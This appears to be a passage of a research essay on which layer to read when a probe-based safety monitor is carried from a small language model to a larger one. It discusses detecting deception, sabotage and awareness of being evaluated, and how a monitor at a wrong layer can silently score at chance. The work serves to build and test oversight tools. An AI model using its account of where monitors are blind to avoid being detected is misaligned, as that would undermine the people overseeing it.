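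Self-repair is a related problem, in which later layers compensate for an intervention. Suppose layer 12 normally adds little to a concept because layer 10 has already supplied it. If we remove layer 10's contribution, layer 12 may add more, and the output may hardly change. Layer 10 then looks unimportant, although the model normally relies on it. Early interventions leave more layers that can compensate, so depth alone could explain the apparent advantage of Henry's later ablations. A deeper model may also have more layers that can compensate, so the layers that look most important could shift towards the output as models get larger. The effect is probably weaker in the upper half of the network, since Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer there hardly changes what later layers compute.

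### Stretching or relocation?

The causal evidence favours stretching, at least for the steps that lead to an output. The Qwen3 patching and function-vector results are the strongest evidence, because in both the effective layers move roughly as much as stretching predicts, and a fixed layer number would predict a clearly different result. The steering sweeps suggest a modest shift towards the input, but they are the least direct evidence because the best layer depends on the steering strength and on how later layers respond to an artificial signal.

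None of the interventions showed a shift like the one in Qwen2.5's evaluation-awareness probes, from the end of the 3B model to the start of the 14B model. But they tested only facts, simple word tasks, a choice between rewards, a comparison of years and a handful of behaviours. They didn't test evaluation awareness, and a concept that describes a whole prompt might scale differently from a fact tied to one subject.

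Patching could test this directly. Researchers would need pairs of prompts that set the same task, one as a test and the other as ordinary use, and a behaviour that differs between the two in both Qwen2.5 3B and 14B. They could then patch activations from one prompt into the other at every layer of each model. If the layers that change the behaviour are at the same relative depth in both models, the probe's peak has moved but the layers where the model uses the concept have not. If they are near the end of the 3B model and near the start of the 14B, both have moved.

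## Which layer should be read in a model of a different size?

Suppose a team has a probe that works at layer 20 of a small model and wants to monitor a larger one. The probe's direction won't carry over, so whichever layer the team reads, it has to run labelled prompts through the larger model and fit a new direction. The team still has to choose a layer, and how much that choice matters depends on the shape of the depth profile.

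### What a wrong layer costs

If s(l) is the AUROC at layer l, the loss from reading that layer is the best AUROC in the model minus the AUROC at the chosen layer:

loss(l) = max s(k) − s(l)

The maximum runs over all layers k of the same model.

The table applies this to layer 20 in six Qwen2.5 models, for two invented concepts. Both concepts peak at a relative depth of 0.70 with an AUROC of 0.90 in every model, so neither their strength nor their relative depth changes with size. Around the peak, each concept's AUROC follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.60 of the network's depth for the concept with the flat profile and 0.12 for the one with the narrow profile.

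| Model | Layers | Relative depth of layer 20 | Flat profile: AUROC | Loss | Narrow profile: AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 3B | 36 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

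With the flat profile, layer 20 is an acceptable choice in all six models. With the narrow profile, a probe at layer 20 works well in the 7B model but is useless in the 14B and 32B models, even though all six encode the concept equally well. The probe also does worse in the 3B model than in the 7B, which would reveal that its scores depend on the number of layers rather than the number of parameters.

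Some real profiles are flat near their peak. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a study of probes for hallucination, found that the best layer was 14 in a Llama model, 16 in a Mistral model and 18 in a Qwen model. It also reports that on one dataset, layers 17 to 21 of the Qwen model all scored above 0.93. An error of two layers would lower the score very little there. This doesn't show how much an error of twenty layers would lower it, and a fixed layer number can produce an error that large in a much deeper model.

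### Five policies

| Policy | Assumption | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | The concept forms after a fixed number of layers | Labelled prompts, activations from one layer | Reads a deeper model too early if the concept stretches |
| Same relative depth | The concept stretches in proportion to layer count | Labelled prompts, activations from one layer | Misses a narrow profile that stretches unevenly |
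| Fresh search in each model | The labelled prompts resemble what the probe will meet in use | More labelled prompts, activations from every layer | Picks a lucky layer, or one that reads surface features |
| Layer matched to a reference model | The concept moves with the rest of the activation | Unlabelled text run through both models, then labelled prompts for one layer | The match reflects larger features and ignores a faint concept |
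| Several layers combined | Some of the layers carry the concept, and their errors differ | Labelled prompts, activations from several layers | Weak layers dilute the good ones |

Keeping the same layer number makes most sense for concepts close to word meaning, which models seem to assemble in their first few layers. For other concepts it is risky, even when there was a good reason for the original choice. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of traits such as altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, uses layer 20 of 28 because it gave stable and interpretable effects, and cites findings that later layers are better suited to steering. Layer 20 is late in that model, but not in the 14B or 32B. Applying the same reasoning to those models would mean using about layer 34 of 48 in the 14B and layer 46 of 64 in the 32B.

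Relative depth is a better default than absolute layer number. The plateaus for places and dates, and most of the interventions on models of different sizes, were at roughly the same fraction of the network's depth. But these matches were approximate, so a layer chosen this way could miss a concept that is readable in only a few layers.

Searching all 64 layers of a new model requires no more runs than reading one, because the model computes every layer's activations in a single pass. The main extra requirement is storage. If the model has 5,000 dimensions, storing one averaged vector per layer for each of 1,000 prompts takes 320 million numbers, or about 640 megabytes at 16 bits each. Storing a separate vector for every token would take 640 gigabytes if each prompt had 1,000 tokens. After the search, the monitor only has to read the chosen layer.

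The team needs labelled prompts for the new model anyway, so the two fixed policies save only this storage and the prompts set aside for choosing a layer. They are still reasonable when labels are scarce, because with 25 prompts per class the noise in each layer's score can easily exceed the loss from reading at a sensible relative depth.

Unlike the other policies, matching by similarity could transfer a probe without any new labels. Suppose a linear map G predicts the small model's activation at its probe layer from the large model's activation at the matched layer. If w is the small model's probe direction, then Gᵀw is the corresponding direction for the large model, by the same algebra as for the maps between the two Qwen models. Fitting G requires only ordinary text. But as with other comparisons of whole activations, a map with a small average error can fail to preserve a weakly encoded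 concept, so the team would still need some labelled prompts to check that the new direction works.

Combining layers reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. The simplest way is to fit a probe at each of several layers and average their scores. The gains over a good single layer are usually small. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, averaging the layers that did best in cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and scoring the rest) beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but by only 0.0004 to 0.0086 in AUROC.

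Averaging across layers can also make the result worse. If one of six layers separates the classes by two standard deviations, the other five carry no signal, and all six have independent errors, the good layer alone has an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging all six reduces the separation to 2/√6 = 0.82 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.72. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, guards against this by dropping any layer whose average loss late in training is 0.6 or more. A constant guess would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. All six layers passed in its final probes, and the highest loss was 0.51. The rule uses only training data, so the evaluation data can still give an unbiased score.

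### What studies of many tasks recommend

Skean and colleagues are usually cited for reading a middle layer. Averaged over their 32 text-embedding tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16%, and it was often about halfway through the network. They also measured entropy, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among a prompt's token vectors. In Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, entropy falls in the middle layers, and it falls further in the larger models. They interpret this drop as filtering out detail that the later layers don't need, and suggest that it reinforces the advantage of the middle layers as models grow. However, a larger drop in entropy doesn't show that the best layer stays at the same relative depth.

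Several of their measures, including how sharply the token vectors turn from one token to the next, correlated strongly with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. None of these measures requires task labels, so they might help shortlist layers when labels are scarce. But they describe a layer's general quality, and a layer that is good for most tasks can still be poor for a particular concept.

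The middle-layer rule may depend on how a model learns. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising up to the last layer in four types of vision transformer. The exception was a vision model that learns by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran over 144,000 probing evaluations on 15 vision models and nine language models. They probed eight points inside every layer, such as the outputs of attention and of the MLP, as well as the residual stream after the layer. They tested the language models (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with 1 to 12 billion parameters) on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages.

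In the language models, the best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. It stayed between 50% and 70% at every size. Odonnat and colleagues therefore propose always reading 60% of the way up, at the rescaled copy of the stream that the MLP receives as input. Compared with reading the last layer's residual stream, this raised average accuracy by 2.44 percentage points, which is 86% of the gain from choosing the best layer and reading point for each model.

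This is good evidence for using relative depth as a default. However, the 60% figure is the average of the best depths in the same nine models, so the rule has not yet been tested on a model that wasn't used to derive it.

The layer and the reading point within it are best chosen together. In every language model, changing both gained more than changing either alone. In all but one, moving to the best layer gained at least as much as moving to the best reading point within the last layer. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth gained only about 0.5 points on average and lost 1.1 in Llama 3 1B, possibly because, without rescaling, a few tokens with very large activations dominate the average over the prompt. The probes also had only 8 to 16 training examples per class, so a difference in scale could easily affect the fit.

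Results also differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table compares accuracy, in percent, when the residual stream of the Llama 3 models is read at the last layer and at 60% depth.

| Task | 1B: last layer | 1B: 60% | 3B: last layer | 3B: 60% | 8B: last layer | 8B: 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian store reviews | 46.3 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 58.9 |
| Italian legal cases | 56.5 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 52.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
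| News in Siswati | 70.8 | 51.6 | 73.2 | 66.6 | 70.8 | 72.1 |

For the reviews, 60% depth is better at every size by about the same amount. For the legal cases, it is worse at every size, by 14.5 points in the 1B model and 5.4 in the 8B. For Siswati news, it is 19.2 points worse in the smallest model and no worse in the largest. The Siswati test has only 80 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. A depth that works well on average can still be a bad choice for one task, and the loss can depend on model size.

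#### A test across sizes that leaves depth open

Odonnat and colleagues tested whether the size of the vision models affects the gain from reading at a better location than the last layer's residual stream. In each of four families, they ranked the sizes by this gain on each of 18 image datasets, then used a Friedman test to check whether some sizes consistently ranked higher than others. They found no significant effect of size in any family, with p-values from 0.19 to 0.89.

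Each family has only three or four model sizes, so the test could easily miss a real effect, as they acknowledge. The test also concerns the size of the gain, not the location of the best layer. Two models could both gain 3 points even if the best layer is near the start of one and near the end of the other.

In the language models, the gain tends to grow with size. It rises from 2.5 points to 3.6 and 4.1 across the three Qwen3 models and from 2.0 to 2.4 and 2.9 in Llama 3, but in Gemma 3 it rises from 2.6 to 3.0 and then falls to 2.8. In two of the three families, always reading the last layer's residual stream therefore loses more points in larger models.

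### Layers in published monitors

Studies of safety monitoring choose their layers in several ways, and some explain the choice better than others.

Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks read one fixed layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe it only as coming from the middle of the model. They didn't compare their probes with ones that read every layer, an approach used in concurrent work, and list this as a limitation. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Changing how the probe combines tokens helped, for example using the highest token score instead of the average.

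Nguyen and colleagues used the stages-oversight prompts to choose a layer for each of their six training sets, then tested the six resulting probes on other collections of test prompts and real user requests. The probe with the highest AUROC on the selection prompts, 0.829, had the advantage of training data from the same benchmark. A probe trained on separate questions scored 0.816 on the selection prompts but did better across the other datasets.

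Two studies allow a rough comparison between model sizes. Both used the same training data to detect high-stakes situations, in which a user's request could have serious consequences. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, a relative depth of 0.39. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose layer 20 of 32 in a smaller model, a relative depth of 0.63. Using the smaller model's relative depth in the larger model would have meant reading layer 50, and using its layer number would have meant reading layer 20, so neither rule would have led to layer 31.

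The later study suggests that the larger model may represent the stakes earlier. But McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by a logistic probe's accuracy, while the later study used a different kind of probe and chose by AUROC, so size may not explain the difference. Without both probes' scores across layers, we can't tell whether layer 50 would have been worse than layer 31.

In the same 32-layer model, the later study's deception probe worked best at a relative depth of 0.375, a quarter of the network away from the high-stakes probe. Changing the concept therefore moved the chosen layer as far as changing the model did. The study attributes the difference between the two probes to complexity, since its deception examples are short statements with a median of six probed tokens, while the high-stakes examples describe whole situations and have a median of 58. A team with several monitors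 may therefore need a different layer for each one, even within a single model.

### How the choice distorts a scaling study

Reading every model at the same relative depth can make a change in where a concept is encoded look like a loss of strength. Suppose the narrow profile from before peaks at a relative depth of 0.70 in a small model but at 0.45 in a large one. Reading both at 0.70 gives an AUROC of 0.90 in the small model and 0.55 in the large one, so a study that did this would report that the concept almost disappears with scale.

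Reading each model at its best layer has the opposite fault of hiding the move, because both models now score 0.90. Peak scores alone hide a similar difference for evaluation awareness. Manek's values for Qwen2.5 3B and 14B are 0.792 and 0.754, but the peaks lie at opposite ends of the network.

Taking the best layer's score also inflates the result, more so in a deeper model because there are more layers to choose from. Suppose a concept is absent from both a 24-layer model and an 80-layer one, and we test each layer on the same 25 prompts per class. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would have an expected AUROC of about 0.66 in the shallow model and 0.70 in the deep one. With 200 prompts per class, the figures would be about 0.56 and 0.57. Real layers share much of their error, so the inflation is smaller, but it is still larger in the deeper model.

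This objection applies to the power-law study of evaluation awareness, because Chaudhary and colleagues plotted each model's best layer. With 400 prompts, this should give the deeper models an extra advantage of at most about 0.01, which is too small to produce a strong trend. A similar study with 50 prompts could show a trend where none exists.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps avoid most of these problems.

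1. Divide the labelled prompts into three parts, for fitting the probes, choosing the layer and reporting the result. Keep variants of the same prompt together.
2. Fit a new direction at every layer of every model, using the same prompts and the same way of combining tokens. A direction borrowed from another layer won't do, because concept directions change between layers.
3. Choose each model's layer on the second part. If several neighbouring layers score about the same, take one from the middle of that group, where a small error in either direction costs least.
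4. Report the whole curve on the third part. Mark both the chosen layer and a fixed relative depth, so that readers can see the loss from each.
5. Test the chosen layer on a second dataset with different wording and format, without choosing again.

The last step matters because the best layer can depend on how closely the test data resemble the model's training data. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on corrupted versions. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer moved earlier. This result comes from vision models and may not apply to text. If it does, a layer chosen on clean examples could be too late for the unusual inputs that matter most in monitoring.

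If there are too few labels to split into three parts, it is reasonable to fix the relative depth in advance, at about 0.6 for a concept that describes a whole text, and accept some loss. Reading two or three layers spread across the middle of the network would limit the loss if that guess is wrong.

### Moving a monitor to a larger deployed model

Teams often develop monitors on small models because experiments on them take less compute. They can use the small model to check whether the training prompts, the probe and the baselines are sound, and to make a first guess at which layer to read in the larger model. To measure how many dangerous inputs the monitor will miss in the larger model, they need to run labelled prompts through the version they deploy.

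The alarm threshold needs resetting too. A probe's raw scores depend on the length of the activation vectors and the probe's direction, which both differ between models and layers. A probe can keep an AUROC of 0.90 in the new model while the old threshold flags everything or nothing. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data that differ in kind from their test data, which gives a more realistic estimate of errors after deployment.

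A monitor can fail silently if it is carried over to a model of a different size with its old layer number. In the narrow example, layer 20 of the 32B model has an AUROC of 0.50, so a monitor there does no better than chance. A team that had fitted a probe at that layer and seen few alarms might not realize that the monitor doesn't work, and might conclude instead that the larger model doesn't represent the concept or that its users are well behaved.

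#### When is a missing signal a missing concept?

A score near chance at one layer is weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the concept may be readable at another layer, or even at the same layer in a slightly different form. In Llama 3 1B, a probe on the residual stream at 60% depth was 51.6% accurate on Siswati news. A probe on the rescaled copy of the residual stream inside the same layer was 74.4% accurate, which is better than the last layer. Much of the information was therefore available at that depth, but the probe failed to pick it up from the residual stream.

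Chance-level scores at every layer are more informative than a chance-level score at one. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes on Llama and Qwen models to detect whether an argument the model had written was deceptive. Accuracy was at chance in the 1.5B models, 70–80% in models above 7B, and over 90% in versions of the larger models trained for reasoning. Across layers, accuracy started near chance, peaked in the middle and fell slightly towards the end. Because they probed layer by layer, a badly chosen layer probably doesn't explain the failure in the small models.

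The small models may still represent deception. A linear probe could miss a representation that is curved or scattered, and arguments written by a 1.5B model may differ less to begin with. But the result shows a risk in developing monitors on small models. A team that tried this method only at 1.5B would have abandoned it, even though it works in the larger models the team presumably wants to monitor.

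A null result rules out less when there are fewer prompts. With 200 prompts per class, an AUROC of 0.50 at a layer chosen in advance makes a true value above about 0.56 unlikely, but with 25 per class that threshold rises to about 0.66. Before reporting that a concept is absent, researchers should probe the same activations for something the model certainly represents, such as the topic of the prompt. If that probe fails too, the problem is probably in extracting the activations or fitting the probe.
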